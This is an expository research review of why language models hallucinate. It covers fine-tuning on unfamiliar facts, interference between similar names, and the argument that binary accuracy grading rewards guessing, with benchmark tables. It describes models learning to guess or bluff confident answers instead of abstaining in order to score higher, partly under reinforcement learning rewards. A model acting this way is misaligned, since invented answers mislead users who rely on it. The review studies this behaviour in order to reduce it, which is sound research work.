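They reasoned that a model has little to connect an unfamiliar question with its answer, but can still reduce its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions get. If it makes the same prediction for all of them, it minimizes its maximum likelihood loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar training examples. Suppose half of those answers are B and half are C. A model that gives each a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per question, while one that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39.

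Kang and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached the mix of answers given for unfamiliar questions in training. That mix was an even spread over all four letters in one version of the model, and half B and half C in the other. Both versions still favored the correct letter on familiar questions.

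They then used trivia questions with short written answers. To measure unfamiliarity, they sampled 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones. They made three fine-tuning sets:

- Every question had its correct answer. On unfamiliar test questions, the model gave more and more wrong answers.
- Unfamiliar questions had the answer "I don't know". The model increasingly gave that reply as test questions became less familiar.
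- The same number of "I don't know" answers fell on questions at random. The model's tendency to abstain no longer depended on whether a question was familiar.

The random set matters most for the imitation account because it reproduces Gao's case of demonstrators whose abstentions don't depend on what the model knows. The model behaved as the formula predicts.

Kang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, the remedy that Schulman and Goldberg preferred. They trained models with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the models moved toward guessing when abstaining scored −3 and toward abstaining when it scored 0. Reinforcement learning therefore prevents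 guessing only if abstaining scores more than a guess does on average, and a reward that treats abstentions and wrong answers alike amounts to binary grading.

Reward models score answers when no answer key is available, and their scores can also be guesses. Kang and colleagues found that reward models trained on unfamiliar examples that were all correct predicted high rewards for unfamiliar answers, including false ones, while those trained on unfamiliar examples that were all false predicted low rewards. Overestimates were more harmful than underestimates because they reward a chatbot for inventing things. On longer writing tasks, such as biographies and plot summaries, chatbots trained with reward models built to avoid overestimates were more accurate than those trained with ordinary reward models.

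### Sorting facts by what the model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (May 2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. The claim they tested, that new facts in fine-tuning can teach a model to hallucinate, was already in circulation. They write in the abstract that it is "often conjectured", and they cite Gao, Schulman and Goldberg among others.

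They first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2 model could already recall. They asked the base model questions about places, people and works from a dataset built on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question appeared in ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most probable token and 16 generated by choosing tokens partly at random. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

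| Category | Most probable answer | Randomly sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right for some prompts | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

For example, the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District in Belize and sometimes Belmopan, so that fact counted as maybe known. It never placed Benedict in Hubbard County, so that fact counted as unknown. The sorting is approximate, since a model might know a fact but fail to produce it. But after fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions correctly, so it can have known very few of them.

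The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and the same mix of question types. No person, place or other item appeared in both the training and the test questions. Training ran for up to 50 passes over the data, long enough for the model to learn every example. Miao and Kearns later fine-tuned only on facts that were new to the model and varied how often each one appeared.

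Gekhman and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than most authors. They count cases in which the base model could answer a question but the fine-tuned model gets it wrong. They mainly use accuracy on the test questions as a proxy for this.

### Slow learning and late damage

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned more of the unknown examples. Ending training at the peak is called early stopping.

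Because the training sets were all the same size, those with more unknown examples had fewer known ones, which alone might lower accuracy. To test this, the researchers also trained models on each set with its unknown examples removed. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference, so the unknown examples had been harmless up to that point. After 50 passes through the data, models trained on the full sets were less accurate than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples.

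A straight-line formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, as shares of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost 4.15 percentage points. In the half-unknown set, accuracy actually fell from 43.0 percent at the early-stopping point to 38.8 percent after 50 passes, although the model had already learned a few of the unknown examples by the earlier point.

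Training on one category at a time shows the damage more clearly.

| Category of training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, early stopping | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
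| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over only unknown facts, the model missed 44 percent of the questions it had known best. The best training facts overall were those it got right only some of the time, rather than those it knew most securely. Training on them helped it answer similar questions without making it worse at the rest.

The harm also extended to seven types of question that the training data did not include. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The harm was smaller for these types, at up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for types the training data did include.

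Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, but they report that other teams found similar results. Ren and others compared training on only known facts with training on only unknown ones, using multiple-choice questions and shorter runs. Their 2024 paper may have appeared around the same time as Kang's. Ghosal and others found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than those fine-tuned on obscure ones.

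### Learned guessing and lost knowledge

These experiments concern two ways fine-tuning can cause hallucinations. Suppose a base model knows Einstein's birthday but not Adam Kalai's. If fine-tuning makes it name a date for Kalai when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", it has learned to guess when it lacks the answer. If it gave 14 March for Einstein before fine-tuning and gives another date afterwards, it has lost knowledge, or at least the ability to use it.

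Gao and Schulman predicted that a model would learn to guess when it lacks a fact. Neither argument implies that it will forget facts it already knows. Goldberg described memorizing an unknown answer as harmless, but in the experiments on PaLM 2, the damage came when the model memorized such answers.

Kang and colleagues measured learned guessing by examining how models respond to unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" is a possible reply. The main results of Gekhman and colleagues measure lost knowledge. Accuracy doesn't measure learned guessing, because it scores an invented date for Kalai the same as an abstention, since neither gives the correct date.

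The timing also suggests two effects. If Kang's reasoning is right, a model should learn to guess early in training, when it knows what sort of answer unfamiliar questions get but has not yet memorized the answers. The loss of known facts came late in training, as the model memorized those answers.

A smaller experiment on PaLM 2 by Gekhman and colleagues is relevant to guessing. They took the fine-tuning set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". They report the share of test questions the model answered and its accuracy on those, so we can calculate the results per 100 questions.

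| Answers given for unknown training questions | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Relabeling cut wrong answers by more than half, but with early stopping it also reduced correct answers by about seven per hundred. Most of the drop in wrong answers was already present at the early-stopping point, before training on unknown facts had measurably damaged the model's knowledge of known ones. The drop therefore can't come mainly from preventing lost knowledge, and it fits the imitation account well. Longer training still slightly reduced the number of correct answers, but the model abstained on those questions instead of giving more false answers.

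Another remedy is to delete the unknown examples. Schulman's version of the account gives more reason than Gao's to expect this to reduce guessing, but the evidence, which is indirect, favors Gao's. A model trained only on highly known facts got 0.6 percent of the unknown test questions right. Deletion had protected what the model knew, but nothing in its training showed it how to abstain, so it presumably answered nearly all of these questions and got nearly all of them wrong.

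Gekhman and colleagues linked the two effects. They thought it likely that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers not grounded in its knowledge, because the harm spread to question types outside the training data. Two years later, Gekhman was part of a team that tested this explanation against others.

### Interference between similar names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first circulated in April 2026, Guy Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues treat the loss of known facts as forgetting. They repeated the earlier experiment on three openly available models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data rose to 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts.

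Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes. The model might have learned to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts, as in the imitation account. It might have run out of capacity to store facts. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way. To distinguish between these causes, they invented places and taught the smallest model which country each was in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both sets used the same kinds of questions and countries, and the model learned all the new facts.

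Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after fine-tuning on a million invented places with city-like names, but by only about 4 points when the names were codes. If the model had simply run out of capacity, the codes should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount. A general habit of answering without knowledge should also have appeared in both cases, since every invented place was equally unknown to the model.

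The researchers then made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind was to that of real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the loss was greater for the kinds more similar to real cities.

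| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their mathematical explanation treats the network as a memory that stores every fact in the same set of weights. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena, and also for Milan, by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two names' representations. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when enough of these small pushes put another country ahead. In the model, the risk of forgetting grows with

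S = number of new facts × mean squared overlap,

and falls with how securely the model held the old fact. This agrees with a separate result for facts that the base model got right only some of the time. Accuracy on those fell by about 21 points in the smallest model, compared with 13 for highly known facts measured in the same way.

The formula orders the four kinds of name correctly, but it fits less well when the number of facts also changes. The model lost 10.3 points with ten thousand city-like names and only about 4 with a million codes. For S to be smaller with the codes, their mean squared overlap would have to be less than a hundredth of that for the city-like names. The measured similarities, 0.45 and 0.71, differ by far less than that. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative, and the similarity they measured may not be the overlap that matters for storage. The experiments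 support interference between similar names more strongly than they support this formula for it.

Interference may not be confined to similar names. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), by Dang and colleagues, Sun and others found that learning a new fact raised the probability of its answer even in irrelevant contexts. This would be like a model producing "Greece" more often in sentences that have nothing to do with Bergadena or any similar place. Dang and colleagues also point out that earlier studies mostly mixed different types of knowledge in the training data and tested them with short questions. They use a controlled dataset of biographies to separate the types and test more than one kind of task.

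### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

If the harm comes from interference, developers should be able to prevent it without giving up the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues used a method called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy. They then trained on known and unknown facts together, adding a penalty whenever the model's probabilities moved away from those of the copy:

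total loss = ordinary loss + λ × divergence from the copy,

with λ set to 1. The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. The ordinary loss can still pull the model toward a new answer, but the penalty discourages it from changing more than it needs to.

Self-distillation reduced the fall in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2. The model still learned 93.4 percent of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that limit changes to the network's weights, instead of its output probabilities, helped much less. Accuracy on known facts was 80 to 83 percent with these methods, 91 percent with self-distillation, and 78 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

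The penalty also worked when the researchers applied it only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but not when they applied it to 76 random tokens. In the Milan example, the most probable tokens would include the rival countries, so one would expect the damage from interference there. The internal representations of known places drifted by about 5 percent under self-distillation, compared with about 11 percent under ordinary fine-tuning on city-like names. With codes, the drift was also about 5 percent.

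A cruder remedy is to keep the model from learning new facts. When the researchers updated only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, the smallest model learned the format but only 1 percent of the unknown facts. Its accuracy on known facts stayed at 93 percent.

The damage is less striking on ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the dataset behind the method that Schulman had warned about. Accuracy on known facts rose from 82 percent to 87 percent after three passes, so developers who stopped there would have seen no loss. After five passes it had fallen to 79.5 percent, which is 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points, or six of the 229 test questions, below the starting point. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85 percent.

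This experiment also does not settle Schulman's prediction about Alpaca-style training, because it measured facts the model already knew. Sheng-Chieh Lin and others (2024), whom Gekhman and colleagues cite, ran a closer test. They fine-tuned a model on text generated either by a pretrained model alone or by one that could look things up. The text generated with lookup presumably contained more facts that the model lacked, and training on it made the model less factual. Schulman expected this outcome, but it could reflect learned guessing, lost knowledge or both.

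### When the effect appears but the mechanism differs

In loose terms, Gao and Schulman predicted that fine-tuning a model on answers it does not know increases hallucination. Experiments on PaLM 2 confirmed this. Because the prediction came well before the experiments, it looks like a clear success by the temporal standard.

A result supports an explanation only if the explanation gives some reason to expect it. The imitation account says that fine-tuning on answers a model doesn't know teaches it to guess. That gives a reason to expect invented answers to questions the model can't answer, but no particular reason to expect wrong answers about facts it already knew, such as those about Einstein or Milan. If interference causes the loss of known facts, that loss confirms the practical warning against fine-tuning on unknown answers, but not the reason behind it. Counting the loss as support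 for the imitation account would mean stretching "learns to guess" to cover a result that nobody had derived from it. This is true whether the account was published before or after the result, because the problem is what the account implies.

The results of Kang and colleagues are better evidence. The learned-guessing account implies that a model will answer unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer it saw for such questions in training, and that training it to abstain on questions chosen without regard to what it knows will not teach it when to abstain. Both happened, and neither Gao nor Schulman could have used the results because they did not yet exist. The account's prediction and mechanism both held, at least for short answers from one model of modest size.

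Kaplan and colleagues present their findings as evidence against the imitation account, which is reasonable for lost knowledge. The findings don't count against learned guessing, because the base model could answer all the test questions, and in Kang's account models guess when a question is unfamiliar. The model may also have treated the codes as a separate category and learned to guess only about them. An experimenter could test this by training one copy of a model on city-like names and another on codes, then asking both about unfamiliar real places, with abstention as an option. If both guess more than before but only the copy trained on city-like names can no longer locate Milan, lost knowledge and learned guessing have different causes.

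According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied these insights when it fine-tuned its Llama 3 models in 2024, by making sure the examples agreed with what the models had learned in pretraining. This precaution makes sense under either explanation, since the model sees no unknown answers that it could learn to imitate or that could interfere with its older facts. When developers do want to add new facts, the two explanations call for different remedies. Self-distillation protects the older facts, but the model gets no practice in saying "I don't know" if every training example still contains an answer.

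## 2025: the claim that accuracy grading rewards guessing

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" and then grade it by a rule that gives no credit for that answer. According to the grading account, this is why hallucination persists after post-training. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang submitted the account to *Nature* on 1 July 2025 and released a preprint on 4 September. Exam boards, engineers and benchmark designers already knew that a scoring rule can encourage guessing. Their new claim was that the rules in common use keep language models hallucinating.

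### Penalties for wrong answers before 2025

Many exams deduct marks for wrong answers or, equivalently, give partial credit for a blank. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics competitions in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. Suppose a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A blind guess then scores 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 on average, the same as a blank. A student who can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing.

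Engineers met the same problem in classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. A program that reads handwritten digits can guess what a smudged digit is or pass it to a person. Passing it on is called the reject option. C. K. Chow analyzed this choice in a 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. The best policy is to reject an item whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, cites Chow as a precedent for its scoring rule.

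By late 2024 OpenAI had a benchmark that separated abstentions from errors. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, including John Schulman, introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with one right answer. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. To make the benchmark hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong.

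The models differed greatly in how often they abstained. The last column below, which is not in the paper, shows scores with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
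| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o, but it does better in the last column because it did not answer three-quarters of the questions.

The F-score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of attempted questions that it got right. If *C* is the share of all questions it got right and *A* the share it attempted, the formula simplifies to 2*C*/(1 + *A*). Attempting one more question raises the score on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o, at 38.4, would gain from any guess with more than about a 19 percent chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the F-score can reward guessing and thanked Adam Kalai, who pointed this out to them in July 2024. They suggested deducting a fixed penalty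 for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of 9, no model they tested would have scored above zero.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on a newer language model, still uses the F-score, applying it to a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions so that abstention carries a limited penalty.

### The rates for o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* compared them with the earlier model o1 on SimpleQA and PersonQA, an internal test about people.

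| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It wrote that o3 made more claims overall than o1, and so more true ones and more false ones, but that more research was needed to understand the cause. The figures attracted dozens of headlines. Willison (2025), a blogger who writes about language models, doubted that they deserved so many and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA.

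If both rates are shares of all questions and the remaining responses are abstentions, o1 abstained on 37 percent of PersonQA and o3 on 8 percent. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. o3 scores higher under binary grading, 59 to 47, but o1 scores higher, 31 to 26, if a point is deducted for each wrong answer. These results were public more than two months before Kalai and colleagues submitted their paper.

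### Why abstaining is never optimal under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess on multiple-choice questions and bluff on written ones. People learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can be worthwhile, but models are always in "test-taking" mode. If two models with the same knowledge are graded on a binary scale, the one that guesses when unsure will score higher than the one that answers "I don't know."

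Observation 1 in the paper generalizes this to any question and any state of knowledge. It assumes a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions, and a binary grader that marks at least one response correct. The model has these rules but not the answer key, so it can only assign probabilities to the possible keys.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Every possible answer key marks at least one response correct, so the probability that some response is correct is 1.
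2. This probability can't be larger than the sum of the probabilities that each individual response is correct, so that sum is at least 1.
3. At least one response must therefore have a probability above zero of being correct. Under binary grading, that probability is also its expected score.
4. Every abstention scores exactly zero, so no abstention can be the best response.

In the birthday example, the probabilities of the 365 dates add up to 1, so the most likely date has a probability of at least 1/365. A model with no information about the person therefore gains at least 0.0027 points on average by naming that date. Access to a search engine doesn't change the argument, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores higher on average by guessing.

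Observation 1 applies only when the grader gives abstentions no points. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks which of two people seen running from a bombing, a Christian and a Muslim, probably planted the bomb. The answer marked correct is that this can't be known, so "I don't know" earns the point.

### The threshold rule

A penalty for errors gives the model a reason to abstain. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*. A model that is right with probability *p* expects to score

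*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

by answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold *t* should therefore set

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*),

because 1 + *L* is then 1/(1 − *t*), and *L*/(1 + *L*) equals *t*. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. Binary grading is the case where both the threshold and the penalty are zero. For the threshold of 0.75, the preprint prints a penalty of 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two-thirds. The *Nature* version gives 3.

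The calibrated model from the start of this report illustrates the effect. Its confidence is 0.9 on 100 questions and 0.2 on another 100.

| | Binary grading | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess at 20 percent confidence | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Model answers all 200 questions | 110 | 20 | −160 |
| Model abstains on the 100 harder questions | 90 | 80 | 60 |

Binary grading ranks the model higher if it makes 80 additional false statements to get 20 more answers right. Either penalty reverses the order.

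Giving credit for abstaining works as well as penalizing errors. If errors score 0 and abstentions score *t*, a model should again answer only when its confidence is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a guess at 20 percent confidence gives up 0.75 points for an expected 0.2. The expected loss of 0.55 is one-quarter of the 2.2 in the table because the scoring scale is one-quarter the size. Kalai and colleagues use this form in their own experiment because the incentive is easier to understand.

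Penalties of this kind were already familiar in work on language models. The scores Goldberg suggested in 2023, for example, set the threshold at 0.55. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks, instead of keeping them for special tests of hallucination, and stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses more often does better when the penalty is low and worse when it is high, so only a perfect model could score best in both cases.

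No single penalty suits every question. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai, discusses a score that Anthropic used in 2026. The score gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so a model should guess whenever it is more than 50 percent confident. This may be reasonable when the question is what an acronym means, but it is reckless when the question is how many people an elevator can hold. Even a birthday can matter a great deal if a hospital uses it to check which treatment a patient should receive. Kalai and colleagues accept that stated thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that models can at least be graded fairly against a threshold they have been told.

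### Ten benchmarks, nine of them binary

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at four popular leaderboards, which together cover ten benchmarks, to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a benchmark of their own.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
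|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The right option in a multiple-choice question | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The right option or an exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | An answer equivalent to the right one | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions, such as a minimum length | None |
| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes its tests | None |
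| WildBench | A score from 1 to 10 from a language model | Partial |

WildBench, the exception, may also favor guessing. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A grader who follows these instructions could score "I don't know" below an answer that is partly made up. Several of the benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, so a bluff may earn the point.

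Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this is no substitute for counting hallucinations. A model that gets every question wrong and reports 0 percent confidence each time has no calibration error.

The survey shows that the best-known capability benchmarks rarely reward abstention. But it covers a small sample, which two of the paper's authors selected, and it leaves out most of HELM, a collection of hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". Most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics, programming or following instructions. None consists mainly of ordinary factual questions, such as someone's birthday, which produce the most familiar hallucinations. If these benchmarks cause models to invent birthdays, a habit of guessing must carry over from exam questions to ordinary factual ones.

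### What accuracy hides on SimpleQA

When OpenAI announced the paper on 5 September 2025, Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem with SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 52 of every 100 questions, and it could have matched o4-mini's accuracy by guessing on those and getting two right. In later runs for the *Nature* version, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 16.0 percent and an error rate of 20.8 percent, while o4-mini had an accuracy of 20.6 percent and an error rate of 76.8 percent.

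SimpleQA was designed to record abstentions separately, so its designers did not intend this ranking. But according to the *Nature* version, people often use accuracy as the headline result. A benchmark can therefore reward guessing in practice even when its full results do not.

The comparison shows that accuracy can rank two models in the wrong order, but it is not an example of accuracy grading causing hallucination. The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was lower than o4-mini's, so the company was not choosing models by that score alone.

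### Reward during training and selection afterward

The claim that grading causes hallucination can mean two things. In reinforcement learning, the grade may itself be the reward. If an automatic check gives 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for anything else, guessing sometimes earns a reward and abstaining never does, so training makes guessing more likely. Grading can also affect which models developers keep. If they keep the ones that score best on benchmarks, they will tend to keep models that guess.

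Kalai and colleagues have described the cause both as selection and as training. The preprint says that developers optimize models to be good test-takers, which could mean either. The announcement says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but motivate developers to build models that guess, which is a claim about selection. A few paragraphs later, it warns that models "will keep learning to guess", which sounds more like a claim about training. When Vempala presented the work in December 2025, he said that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as badly as errors, citing the fact that evaluations are binary. But a developer can train with one scoring rule and evaluate with another. The *Nature* version puts more weight on selection, saying that developers in effect optimize scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms.

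The two versions of the claim call for different remedies. If the reward causes the guessing, a developer can solve the problem alone by changing the reward, and researchers should see abstentions become rarer during a single training run. If selection causes it, abstentions need not become rarer during any single run, but the models that developers keep should abstain less than the ones they discard. In that case, changing the reward would help only if the developer were willing to publish lower scores.

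Katie Kang and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a reward which treats abstentions like wrong answers can teach a model to guess. Observation 1 identifies which response maximizes the expected score, but not by how much, and it does not show that models trained in practice have learned to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns an average of 0.25 points more than abstaining. On a birthday, it earns only 0.0027 points more, so a penalty of 0.003 points for unsupported claims would make abstaining the better choice. Binary rewards should therefore teach guessing strongly where lucky guesses are common and very weakly where they are rare. The grading account can explain invented birthdays only if models learn to guess on questions where it raises the score more and then do the same on birthdays, or if they have some partial knowledge that makes a guess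 better than blind.

Many models also abstain far more often than is optimal under Observation 1. Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75 percent of SimpleQA, and GPT-5-mini on more than half. Their developers must have introduced some incentive to abstain that outweighed any pressure from binary grading. For example, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

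Rewards based on human preferences are not binary, so if they encourage guessing because raters can't spot false answers, binary grading is not the cause. Vempala's talk used the GPT-4 calibration plots to show that post-training harms calibration, but for the same reason, the plots are not evidence that binary grading caused the harm.

o3 hallucinated more than o1 and made more claims, both correct and incorrect, as a model that learns to guess should. This looks like better evidence, but OpenAI trained both models with large-scale reinforcement learning, and o1 abstained much more often. This kind of training can't explain the difference unless something about it changed, such as the reward or the mix of questions, and OpenAI did not identify a cause.

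Selection is harder to check. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model that declines 100 questions on which it had a 20 percent chance loses about 2 percentage points, enough to lower its leaderboard rank. If its chance on each was 1 in 365, it loses about 0.03 points, too little to notice. The SimpleQA reruns suggest that declining can lower accuracy substantially on real factual questions, since GPT-5-mini scored 4.6 points below o4-mini, although part of that gap may be because the two models know different things. The most direct evidence would be a comparison between released models and the versions developers rejected, but developers seldom publish results for the rejected versions.

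### An explanation of a known behavior

Kalai and colleagues present the grading account as an explanation of why hallucination persists despite extensive work to remove it. That persistence is therefore accommodated evidence, as is the more specific finding that models answer wrongly when they could abstain. The SimpleQA paper documented this finding in November 2024, and *HalluLens*, a collection of hallucination tests released in April 2025, summarized those results as showing that models often give incorrect answers when they should abstain.

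The preprint says that its authors are "not the first to realize that binary grading does not measure hallucination", and the announcement says that penalizing confident errors is not a new idea. Adam Kalai had objected to the F-score a year before the submission, so his concern with how scores reward guessing predates the o3 results, although the published account came after them.

Earlier researchers mostly tried to build better tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' own contribution is to argue that even a perfect test would not be enough. They compare hallucination with a chatbot's habit of opening its replies with "Certainly". A single test can end that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's score on anything else. But a model that stops guessing loses points on most other benchmarks, so developers who adopt a method for reducing hallucination see their models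 rank lower on the leaderboards.

Observation 1 has no adjustable parts and its proof uses no data about language models, so nobody could have fitted it to their behavior. The claim that real models hallucinate because of binary grading is much more flexible. A supporter can attribute a model's guesses to its benchmarks and its abstentions to some other incentive, so neither would count against the claim. The claim becomes testable when someone changes only the scoring rule. If grading matters as much as Kalai and colleagues believe, giving credit for abstention on the main leaderboards should lead developers to release models that hallucinate less. None of the four leaderboards they surveyed had made that change when the preprint appeared.

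## 2025 and 2026: tests of the grading explanation

The grading explanation implies that a model will guess less if developers give credit for abstaining and change nothing else. They can give that credit through the reward during training, or through the score they use to choose between finished models. Research on rewarding abstention during training began before Kalai and colleagues released their preprint in September 2025. The *Nature* version of their paper added an experiment on choosing between finished models.

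### Guessing after training with a binary reward

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, May 2025) measured how often four models declined unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning on competition math. Three were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the fourth was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but the reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else.

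All four models declined to answer less often after training. On word problems with missing information, the rate for one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 30 to 8 percent, and the other three ended at 1 percent or less. The rate also fell on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, although the training contained only math. The grading explanation can account for invented birthdays only if training on one kind of question affects answers to other kinds in this way.

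Shi and colleagues made the incentive argument themselves four months before the preprint. They blamed reward functions that fail to discourage overconfident answers, and wrote that such training implicitly encourages models to give a definite answer when abstaining would be better.

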